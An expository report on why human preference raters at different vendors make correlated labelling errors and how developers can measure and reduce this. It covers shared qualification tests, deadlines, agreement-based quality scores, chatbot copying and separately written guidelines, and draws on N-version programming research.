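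Suppose applicants must match the answer key on at least 16 of 20 pairs of responses to become raters. The key is correct for 16 of the pairs, and every applicant matches it on those 85% of the time. For the other four, the key wrongly favours the longer response. Applicants who like long answers match it on those pairs 90% of the time, and other applicants 30% of the time. About 86% of the applicants who like long answers will pass, compared with 35% of the others. If the two groups of applicants are the same size, those who like long answers will make up 71% of the raters. The same thing happens at every vendor that uses the test, so adding more of these vendors won't reduce the shared error caused by the four bad questions. If each vendor wrote its own test, the faults would probably differ and at least partly cancel out.

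Developers rarely publish their qualification tests, so outsiders can't tell how often vendors use the same test. Even when vendors do their own screening, some of it is similar. Bianet describes vendors that use an AI avatar to interview applicants and assess their pacing and enunciation as well as their technical answers. If several vendors select for fluent, confident speakers, their raters may also favour fluent, confident responses, but no one appears to have tested this on preference labels.

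An in-house team is the most likely source to have separate workers, but its training is often less separate from the vendor's, because the team may write the guideline, answer the vendor's questions about it and review the vendor's labels. Each correction moves the vendor closer to the team's view. If the team wrongly prefers a cautious answer and keeps returning labels that favour a direct one, the vendor's raters will learn to prefer caution too. A developer that wants the in-house team as an independent check should have it label some items without seeing the vendor's labels, preferably using people who didn't help train the vendor.

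Raters can also carry habits from one vendor to another without the developer's involvement. Stewart and colleagues note that when participants on crowd platforms are familiar with experiments, this affects their answers to commonly used measures. A rater who has spent months on a project that rewarded bullet points might similarly keep choosing them on the next project, at least until a trainer corrects the habit.

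Workers also exchange advice. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020), which draws on the same international survey as Berg et al., estimates that workers do about 20 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, including taking qualification tests and looking up clients in workers' forums. Workers aren't paid for the time they spend on a test they fail, so they have an incentive to share what the examiners want. Bianet found applicants on Reddit asking how to pass Mercor's interview, and ifeng reports that workers who discuss their projects in public forums give nicknames to projects that already have code names.

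The conversations reported so far are mainly about finding work and getting hired. They would matter more for error correlation if raters also told each other which kind of response usually wins. Messages within a single vendor could also correlate raters' errors. The specialist in Bianet's article worked under criteria that kept changing, and her team leaders rarely answered requests for clarification on the project's Slack channel. Raters who can't get an official answer have to guess or copy a colleague, and a rule that spreads through one vendor's channel becomes a source effect. The two vendors share the error only if the rule also reaches the other vendor or raters there make the same guess.

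### Deadlines that encourage shortcuts

Vendors commonly set a time limit for each task, and workers report that the limits get tighter as projects go on. In the ifeng article, a retail expert's limit fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. In Bianet's account, the client sharply cut the time per task, and workers received no pay for assignments that ran over.

Raters who have too little time to compare two long responses will look for quick clues. They may choose the longer or more neatly formatted response, because they can see length and formatting without checking whether the content is correct. If raters at another vendor judge the same pair and are also short of time, the same clues will be quickest for them, so both groups can adopt the same shortcut without any contact.

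A client's influence over its vendors makes it more likely that several of them will be under pressure at once. Silva found that a single technology company sometimes accounts for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while large clients keep several vendors and can move work between them. Such a vendor would find it hard to refuse a tighter deadline. If the developer sets the same price and time limit for all its vendors, the incentive to take shortcuts comes from the developer, and adding a vendor won't remove it.

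But tight time limits don't always lead to worse labels. In the ifeng article, a television writer at Mercor describes turning off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and continuing unpaid when he exceeded the limit. He was afraid of losing his place on the project if he seemed slow, but he didn't cut corners. A developer therefore can't judge care from recorded hours, since they understate how long diligent people work.

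The interviews show that workers feel this pressure, but many of the tasks they describe involve writing prompts or marking schemes, and none of the accounts measures how a deadline changes preference labels. A developer could measure this fairly easily by giving randomly chosen raters at each vendor twice as long for the same pairs. If both vendors' raters choose the longer response less often when they have more time, the deadline is producing a shared error.

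### Quality scores that reward agreement

Vendors try to prevent careless work by scoring their raters, usually by comparing some of their labels with those of an expert or other raters. The scores can affect pay and access to further work. On Mechanical Turk, for example, clients can restrict tasks to workers whose past work other clients have mostly approved. Bianet describes highly qualified contractors who worried that a single poorly rated task would end their contract.

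Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how well such checks work for preference labels. In their model, a rater judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The probability that the rater agrees with an expert is

(1 + cη)/2

where c measures how strongly the rater's and the expert's preferences align, averaged over the items. If most pairs are close calls, c is small, and even a careful rater will often disagree with the expert. With c = 0.4, someone who judges every item carefully agrees with the expert 70% of the time, and someone who is careful on only 80% of items agrees 66% of the time. To tell these two people apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, a vendor would have to check about 1,500 labels per person.

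The researchers also calculated the best that any expert check could do on four public preference datasets. For three of them, a reasonably reliable verdict needed between 100 and 500 checked labels per rater. They consider this impractical if a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the vendor wants a weekly check. They propose showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they give the same answer. The probability of a repeated answer is

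(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. With δ = 0.1, the fully careful rater repeats 95% of answers and the one who is careful on 80% of items repeats 86%. About 110 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish them.

Both checks model careless rating as a coin flip, which is a weakness for a developer concerned about dependence. Averaging removes the individual errors of raters who flip coins, but a rater who always picks the longer response makes errors that others may share. This rater would score 100% on the repetition test, above the careful rater's 95%. If the expert chooses the longer response on 70% of pairs, this rater would also agree with the expert as often as the fully careful rater does. Two vendors could therefore both report excellent quality scores while their raters follow the same shortcut. The developer can detect this shortcut by adding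 pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse.

Paying for a score encourages whatever behaviour raises it. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. As the number of checks n grows, the loss from not observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the steady scheme, but only about as fast as 1/√(n log n) under the threshold bonus. Quadrupling the checks would cut the first loss to a quarter and the second to slightly less than half. The steady scheme is therefore the better way to pay for effort, provided the score measures effort.

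If raters are scored on agreement, they do best by predicting the choice of the person they have to agree with. Suppose a rater believes response A is better but expects 70% of colleagues to choose B because it is longer. If the vendor pays for matching the majority, the rater should choose B. Raters at a second vendor with the same scheme can reason the same way, and length is an easy feature for all of them to coordinate on. Liu and colleagues don't model this behaviour, and it is unclear how often preference raters do this. Raters are most tempted on close calls, where their own opinion is weak.

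Scoring raters against an expert avoids that problem, but if the developer gives both vendors the same expert answers, raters at both will learn to reproduce the expert's habits, including any mistakes. If each vendor used a different expert, those mistakes would mostly become source effects, which a second vendor can dilute. The labels would be less consistent, though, because raters at the two vendors would be aiming at different standards.

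### The same chatbot at every vendor

Workers with different employers, languages and pay can still make the same errors if they use the same chatbot. ifeng reports that data companies strictly forbid raters to use AI because their customers are paying for human judgement. Staff at these companies describe weeding out AI-generated work as a constant battle. The retail expert whose time limit fell to three and a half hours turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help with her prompts. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human.

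Her task was to write prompts that a model couldn't answer, which is harder to hand over to a chatbot than choosing between two responses. A rater can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice with a single click, which leaves the vendor no wording to inspect.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how strongly a model's suggestions affect people's labels. Their experiment used 410 crowdworkers from Prolific and was preregistered, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance. In the main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid vaccination and chose which of 20 themes applied. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, one as plain text, one as text with a disclosure that the suggestions came from AI, and one as highlighted options.

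| Required agreement among the five people | GPT-4's suggested themes that the unaided group also chose | GPT-4's suggested themes that the assisted groups also chose |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Without GPT-4's suggestions, the majority found that four excerpts mentioned basing a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when the suggestions were shown as text. The assisted workers felt more confident but weren't faster. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they apparently understood the task and still followed the model. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that showing several people the same suggestions inherently raises measured agreement between them, which a developer could mistake for better quality.

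If one vendor's raters consult GPT-4 and another's consult Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, they may still make some of the same mistakes. The researchers compared sets of labels using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when one set misses or adds themes relative to the other. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against those of the unaided majority, and Llama's scored 0.44. The two models' labels scored 0.62 against each other. The higher score between the models suggests that they share some errors, although some of the gap may come from noise in the human labels, since people often disagreed about the themes.

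The experiment doesn't measure how many preference labels come from chatbots. Participants chose themes rather than choosing between responses, and the researchers showed them suggestions they hadn't asked for. Raters who seek out a chatbot's opinion may rely on it more, while specialists may rely on it less. Raters also have good reason to hide their chatbot use from anyone who asks.

A simple calculation shows how much the rate of copying matters. Suppose two vendors' raters and a chatbot are each right on 80% of items, and their errors are unrelated. Raters at both vendors copy the chatbot on a random share of items and judge the rest themselves.

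| Share of labels copied | Error correlation between vendors | Both vendors wrong | Vendors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| 30% | 0.09 | 5.4% | 29.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 14.2% | 11.5% |

If raters copy the chatbot at random, the correlation between their errors is the square of the share copied, because copying causes a shared error only when both raters copy the same item. Occasional copying then raises the correlation only slightly. But raters are more likely to copy on difficult items, and the same items will often be difficult at both vendors. If raters at both vendors copy the same 30% of items, the correlation is 0.30 rather than 0.09, and both vendors are wrong on 8.8% of items.

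In this example, two raters at different vendors are as likely to share the chatbot's errors as two raters at the same vendor, so adding a second vendor doesn't reduce these errors. If the chatbot were more accurate than the raters, it would improve the average label but still make the remaining mistakes more alike. The developer would then be paying human prices for AI feedback that it could have collected directly for much less.

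A developer can look for copying from chatbots by running several popular ones on items whose correct labels it already knows and picking out the items they get wrong. If both vendors make the chatbots' mistakes on these items much more often than trusted raters working under supervision without AI, copying is a likely explanation. The comparison with supervised raters is necessary because people and chatbots can also prefer the same bad response for the same reason, such as its length.

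## Do separately written guidelines make errors independent?

A developer can try to make its sources more independent by having a different person write the guideline for each. This can help when the guidelines set the same standard but draw attention to different problems, because raters will then tend to make different mistakes. If the guidelines set different standards, raters will disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. Both kinds of difference increase disagreement between sources, so they are easy to confuse.

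### Different errors and different standards

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was. Response A gives three correct sentences. Response B gives a full page on her life and work, but has the wrong year for her second Nobel Prize. One vendor's guideline requires raters to prefer a response without factual errors over one with them. Another vendor's guideline tells raters to choose the more useful response and forgive small slips. Careful raters will choose A at the first vendor and B at the second. A third label wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it would depend on which guideline the third rater followed. If the developer pools the labels, the reward model learns to score the two responses about equally.

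Suppose both guidelines contain the strict rule, but one illustrates it with wrong dates and the other with misquotations. Raters will probably get better at spotting the kind of error in their examples. Take 1,000 pairs like the one above, each with a short correct response and a longer one containing a single error. Half the errors are wrong dates and half misquotations. Raters miss 10% of the errors of the kind their guideline illustrates and 40% of the other kind, and whenever they miss the error they choose the longer response. If the developer's standard is the strict one, the results are as follows.

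| Guidelines | Vendor 1 wrong | Vendor 2 wrong | Both wrong | Vendors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict, both illustrate wrong dates | 25% | 25% | 8.5% | 33% |
| Both strict, one illustrates dates and the other misquotations | 25% | 25% | 4.0% | 42% |
| Vendor 1 strict (dates), vendor 2 lenient | 25% | 100% | 25% | 75% |

If the vendors' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 6.25% of pairs. With different examples, both are wrong less often, and a third rater who checks the facts can resolve the disagreements. With different standards, the vendors disagree on three-quarters of the pairs, and vendor 2 corrects none of vendor 1's mistakes. A developer that only counts disagreements can't tell which situation it is in.

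A team could find out why two raters disagree by asking raters to record which rule they applied, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes for labelling in general. If the two cite different rules, the guidelines probably conflict. If they cite the same rule, one of them has probably missed something or interpreted the rule differently.

The developer also has to decide whose judgement the labels should express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labels that extend the designers' judgement from labels that serve as evidence or carry authority. The paper puts InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in the first group. InstructGPT's designers said "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the labelling instructions and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If a developer has that aim, a guideline that sets a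 different standard produces wrong labels, even when raters follow it carefully.

Annotators who follow the same guideline may still apply different standards. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that people interpret identical questions differently and sometimes answer without having a real opinion. They found that removing highly inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets changed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

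### Twenty-seven programs from one requirement

Software engineers have run the closest experimental test of whether separate teams make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Airbus used two versions for part of the wing controls of its A310. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

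Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested 27 programs that students wrote from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program also had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

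The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Programs written at separate universities still failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together on about two tests, but they did so on 325.

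About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematical knowledge, not to the specification. Rewriting the specification for each team might not have removed such faults. By analogy, a second guideline won't help raters notice an error in a subject that neither vendor's raters understand.

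The programmers were students working on fairly short programs, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that later experiments also found versions failing together more often than independence would predict.

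Littlewood and colleagues report that letting three of the 27 programs vote was still, on average, about ten times as reliable as using a single program. Some trios, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why people who never meet fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a model that explains these shared failures without any contact between programmers. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. This measures how difficult the input is. If two programmers work independently, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

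P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. E[θ]² is the figure that independence would give. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice the versions will fail together more often than that. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and another version is then more likely to fail on it too.

In the Marie Curie example, raters with the dates guideline have a θ of 0.1 for wrong dates and 0.4 for misquotations at both vendors. The average θ is 0.25 and its variance is 0.0225, so both vendors are wrong on 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.085 of pairs, the 8.5% in the table. The extra 0.0225 arises because misquotations are harder for both vendors.

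The difference can be much larger when most inputs are easy. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of inputs never cause any program to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average, and two independently written programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Two very accurate vendors could similarly share most of their errors if those errors fall on a few very hard pairs.

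### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs that teams produce by different methods, such as using different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. This happens in the second row of the table, where the raters who are good with dates are bad with quotations and vice versa. The covariance there is −0.0225, so both vendors are wrong on 0.0625 − 0.0225 = 0.040, or 4%, of pairs.

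Negative correlation is hard to find in real data. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions for two experiments. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. They still expect two different methods to beat one method used twice, as long as both methods produce equally reliable programs.

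A separate guideline can increase shared errors if it is badly written. Suppose raters using the misquotation guideline miss 30% of misquotations and 70% of wrong dates. Their errors still correlate negatively with those of the vendor that uses the dates guideline, but the two vendors make errors on the same 9.5% of pairs, compared with 8.5% when both use the dates guideline.

Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods under majority voting, where two out of three versions have to agree. Littlewood and colleagues note that three different methods can even do worse than one method used three times. A developer who takes a majority vote of three vendors' labels therefore can't assume that three guidelines are better than one, even if all three are equally good.

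*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines another trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Calibrating two vendors on the same examples could have the same effect. For example, if the developer replaced its two strict guidelines with a shared course, raters at each vendor might miss 5% of wrong dates and 30% of misquotations.

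| Approach | Each vendor wrong | Both wrong | Vendors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guidelines with different examples | 25% | 4.0% | 42% |
| Shared calibration course | 17.5% | 4.6% | 26% |

The shared course is clearly better if each pair gets only one label. If both vendors label every pair and an expert settles the disputes, separate guidelines leave slightly fewer mistakes undetected but give the expert many more disputes to settle. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much the expert costs.

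### What carries over from programs to labels

Difficulty should play much the same role in preference labeling as it does in software. Some pairs contain an error that few people would notice under any guideline, so raters at every vendor will tend to mislabel them. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to redundant systems in general.

Labels are worse suited to this approach than programs in one respect. Two faulty programs can produce different wrong outputs, so comparing them can reveal a fault. A rater choosing between two responses can be wrong in only one way, so two wrong labels for the same pair always match.

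The size of the effect won't carry over to preference labels. Knight and Leveson's programs rarely failed, so coincident failures could be ten times as common as expected. Two vendors that are each wrong on 20% of pairs can both be wrong on at most 20% of pairs, which is five times the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

The largest difference is that Knight and Leveson had a reference program with the correct answers. If one response is witty and the other is plain, there may be no correct label, and the models can't be applied until the developer sets a standard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and AI to label preference data, separated objective pairs from subjective ones whose labels people might dispute. Its best labelling method matched the original human labels on 93% of the objective pairs but only 84% of the subjective ones. A second guideline might well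 produce different mistakes about the same facts on objective pairs, but it is more likely to change the standard on subjective ones.

Sometimes a developer wants two standards, as Meta did when it wrote separate helpfulness and safety guidelines for Llama 2. The labels then measure different qualities, so the developer shouldn't treat them as two measurements of the same one.

### Experiments that change the instructions

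Public experiments that randomly assign human preference raters to separately written guidelines are hard to find. *AIR* (2025) compares six annotation prompts of varying complexity for preference data, but the annotators are AI models. The best evidence on people comes from other labelling tasks.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive guidelines, which ask annotators for their own opinions, from prescriptive ones, which ask them to apply a specified standard. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups and had everyone judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Earlier annotators had disagreed about every post. In the table, Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

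| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed criteria greatly increased agreement, but the short definition did not. A developer that wants two vendors to apply the same standard therefore probably needs to describe it in detail. Two short guidelines may look consistent but still leave most of the decision to the raters' own opinions.

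Both vendors also have to use the same criteria. Two vendors with different detailed guidelines could each report a kappa near 0.78 among their own annotators and still disagree with each other on many items.

Röttger and colleagues also found that the posts people disagreed on within the personal-opinion group didn't differ systematically from those people disagreed on within the short-definition group. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some items are hard for everyone, but supports it only indirectly, since the posts had no agreed correct label.

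Smaller changes can also affect labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All five groups read the same definitions and examples, and only the layout differed. One group answered both questions on a single screen, two answered them on separate screens in opposite orders, and two answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other.

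Across layouts, the share of tweets labelled offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%, and the share labelled hate speech from 26.8% to 33.5%. The single-screen layout had the lowest rate for both. Two vendors can therefore produce different labels from the same guideline if their labelling software differs.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate BERT text classifier on each group's labels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

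| Comparison | Agreement between majority labels | Agreement between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, single screen against the other layouts | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |
| Offensive language, among the other four layouts | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Hate speech, all five layouts | 0.48–0.60 | 0.75–0.84 |

The models agreed with one another more than the labels did, probably because training averaged out much of the individual error. For offensive language, however, the model trained on labels from the single-screen layout still differed noticeably from the other four. Its balanced accuracy for offensive language was slightly lower on the combined test labels from all five groups, at 0.772 compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the others.

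Kern and colleagues write that layout effects are noise if each tweet has one true label, but if the labels from different layouts are equally valid, the researcher has changed the concept that the model learns. They also cite survey research showing that wording affects opinion questions more than factual ones. Preference labels often involve opinions, so they may be at least as sensitive to such changes as the tweet labels.

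Examples in the instructions seem to influence workers particularly strongly. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or other test items. For each dataset, they identified the most common wording pattern in the instructions' examples, such as questions that begin with "how long". On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the workers' items. In five datasets, it was more common in the workers' items than in the examples.

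Such a pattern might be common because it suits the task, so the researchers also ran a small test. Ten participants wrote questions for two tasks, with or without examples in the instructions. For questions about how long events last, the usual pattern made up 68% of questions with examples and 38% without. For questions that require readers to work out whom a text refers to, it made up 32% with examples and 8% without. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern was less common without examples in both tasks.

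These people were writing questions, and raters who compare responses might copy examples less. But raters could still pick up an unintended habit from a guideline. If the better response is also the longer one in eight of its ten examples, they may learn to favour length. Raters given guidelines with different examples would probably learn different habits, and a developer can dilute each habit by using both vendors. The 38% also shows that many people use the same pattern without seeing any examples, and a second guideline won't necessarily change such habits.

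Parmar and colleagues suggest showing every worker a different random sample from a large pool of examples. For preference labels, this might make errors independent more cheaply than writing a second guideline. Raters at the same vendor would pick up different habits from their examples, so averaging several raters' labels would reduce the effect of those habits. The developer could also keep a single standard for everyone.

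### What two guideline authors still share

Two guidelines with a common origin are less independent than they look. Knight and Leveson describe earlier work that used three specifications, all written by one person but each in a different specification language. They call the independence of these specifications "syntactic only", and the earlier researchers reported 21 related faults. If one person on a developer's staff writes the guidelines for both vendors, the wording may differ, but that person's misunderstandings will probably appear in both.

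Separate guideline authors will usually work from the same client brief. They need it to aim at the same standard, but they will also inherit its mistakes. If the brief describes a good answer as "thorough", both authors may choose long responses as good examples. Clarifications can also spread mistakes. When one programmer's question revealed a general flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent the answer to all the programmers. A developer has good reason to do the same when one vendor asks about a difficult case, but a bad answer then affects both vendors.

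Guideline authors may also consult the same public material. Knight and Leveson let their students use any reference books they liked, because separate companies would have access to the same books. Two vendors can start from the same published template, and if both keep its examples, their raters may pick up the same habits.

Using the same chatbot could have a similar effect, even if the guideline authors never see each other's work. If authors at two vendors ask it for example pairs, and the better response in each pair usually has headings and bullet points, raters at both vendors may learn to prefer that formatting. Parmar and colleagues recommend using language models to rephrase examples for variety, but two authors who use the same model might make their guidelines more alike. It isn't publicly known how often guideline authors use chatbots this way.

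Separate guidelines can lose their benefit even when they overlap only partly. In the Marie Curie example, suppose a shared brief moves the misquotation guideline halfway towards the dates guideline, so that its raters miss 25% of each kind of error. Both vendors are then wrong on 6.25% of pairs instead of 4.0%, and their errors are no longer negatively correlated.

A developer can look for these problems before it pays for much labelling. Knight and Leveson mention a project that began with two independent specifications and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote the programs. Guidelines in ordinary language can't be checked that way, but a few raters could apply each draft to the same 50 difficult pairs and note the rule behind each choice. If the rules conflict, the developer should choose one standard and correct both drafts. It can leave differences between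 the drafts in place where the rules agree and raters miss different errors.

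## How often do separate vendors, regions and teams agree or err together?

A developer can find out whether two sources make the same mistakes by having both label the same items and comparing their labels with reference labels it trusts. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find for preference labels. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as outlining surgical instruments in images, recognising emotions in faces and judging whether a chatbot's reply is safe.

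### Measuring error correlation

Suppose two vendors label the same pairs and each is wrong on 25% of them. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of pairs. If the developer finds that both are wrong on 12%, their errors are correlated. For error rates e₁ and e₂, the correlation is

(share both wrong − e₁e₂) / √( e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂) )

which here gives 0.0575/0.1875, or about 0.31.

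The overlap set is only a sample, so this figure is uncertain.

| Items in the overlap set | Both wrong if errors were unrelated | Both wrong in the example | Standard error of the correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 48 | 0.054 | 0.20 to 0.41 |
| 1,000 | about 63 | 120 | 0.034 | 0.24 to 0.37 |

If the true correlation were zero, the correlation measured on an overlap set of 400 items could still easily fall anywhere from −0.10 to 0.10. A few hundred items are enough to detect strong dependence, but not to confirm that two vendors are nearly independent.

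An error correlation of 0.31 between raters at different vendors is hard to interpret alone, because hard pairs raise the correlation between any two raters. The developer also needs the correlation between two raters at the same vendor. If that is also 0.31, a rater from the second vendor is no more independent than another rater from the first. If it is 0.60, using the second vendor avoids about half of the dependence.

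Mistakes in the reference labels also distort the measured correlation between vendors' errors. Suppose two vendors are each wrong on 20% of pairs, their errors are unrelated, and the reference label is wrong on a random 5% of pairs. When the reference is wrong and both vendors are right, the developer records a shared error. The measured correlation is then about 0.10 instead of zero. Developers should therefore build the reference set from pairs where someone can confidently establish which response is better, even though such pairs are probably easier than average.

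### What agreement shows without reference labels

Two vendors that are each wrong on 25% of pairs, with an error correlation of 0.31, agree on 74% of pairs. Two vendors that are each wrong on about 15% of pairs and make unrelated errors also agree on 74%. Both vendors are wrong on 12% of pairs in the first case and 2.4% in the second.

With more labellers, the pattern of votes contains more information than a single agreement rate. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) works out how much for classification algorithms. Three labellers choosing between two labels can vote in eight ways. If their errors are independent, the eight counts determine how common each label is and how accurate each labeller is on it, apart from a mirror-image solution that swaps right and wrong. If their errors are correlated, the equations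 that assume independence almost always give an impossible answer, in which the share of items with a given label does not correspond to a whole number of items.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call this a nearly perfect detector of dependence, but admit that it has limited practical use because some correlation is expected in any real sample. With four labellers, an analyst can solve the equations for each group of three and compare the answers. They conjecture that perfectly consistent answers would prove independence, but haven't proved this for choices between two labels.

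Preference labels are a harder case, because which response appears as A is arbitrary. If the developer shuffles the order, A is the better response about half the time, and a vendor that doesn't favour either position is equally accurate whichever response is better. The votes of three vendors then show only how often each pair of vendors agrees. If every pair agrees on 68% of items, the vendors could each be right 80% of the time with unrelated errors, or about 72% of the time with errors that correlate at 0.2.

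With a fourth vendor, a developer without reference labels can detect a group of vendors that share errors with each other more than with the rest, but it still can't detect errors that all the vendors share. Suppose four vendors are each right on 80% of items, and raters at two of them consult the same chatbot, so that those two vendors' errors correlate at 0.5. The two will agree on 84% of items, while every other pair agrees on 68%. But if raters at all four vendors consult the chatbot equally often, all the agreement rates rise together and no pair stands out.

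### Agreement within a pool and between pools

A developer can also compare how well raters agree within each source and across sources. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, proposed a measure for this. It takes pairs of ratings for the same item, one from each pool of raters, and compares how often they differ with how often ratings of randomly paired items differ:

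κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

A value of 1 means that raters from the two pools always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce. Two pools can have a low κₓ simply because the raters in each are noisy, so the researchers also divide it by the pools' internal reliability:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(reliability of pool 1 × reliability of pool 2)

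Normalised κₓ estimates how strongly the two pools' average ratings would correlate if each pool had so many raters that individual errors disappeared. This adjustment matters for preference data because reliability is often low. Wong and colleagues cite typical values of 0.3 to 0.5 for evaluations of user satisfaction or preference. Two vendors that each had an internal reliability of 0.4 would have a κₓ of only 0.4 before normalisation, even if their rater pools were statistically identical.

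The researchers tried the measure on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur saw the same videos on the same platform and filled in the same form.

| Emotion | Cities | Reliability within each city | κₓ between cities | Normalised κₓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
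| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For sadness, raters in Mexico City agreed with raters in Budapest almost as well as with each other. For contentment, raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other more than raters in the other two cities did, but they did not detectably agree with raters in either of those cities. A buyer who judged quality by internal agreement would have picked Kuala Lumpur, although its raters were evidently looking for something different from the others.

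Neither version of κₓ requires a correct answer, so both suit subjective tasks, but neither measures accuracy. A normalised κₓ near 1 means a second pool would return nearly the same averages as the first, including any mistakes. A low value can come from different errors or different standards.

Wong and colleagues recommend having trusted annotators relabel a random sample of a dataset. If crowd annotators agree with each other much more than the trusted annotators do, Wong and colleagues suspect collusion or guidelines that oversimplify the task. A preference vendor whose raters always choose the longer response would produce this pattern.

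### Four annotation companies and a crowd

The most direct public comparison of commercial vendors is *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022). Four professional annotation companies and workers on Mechanical Turk outlined surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. The companies' 156 annotators and 708 crowdworkers labelled 14,040 images.

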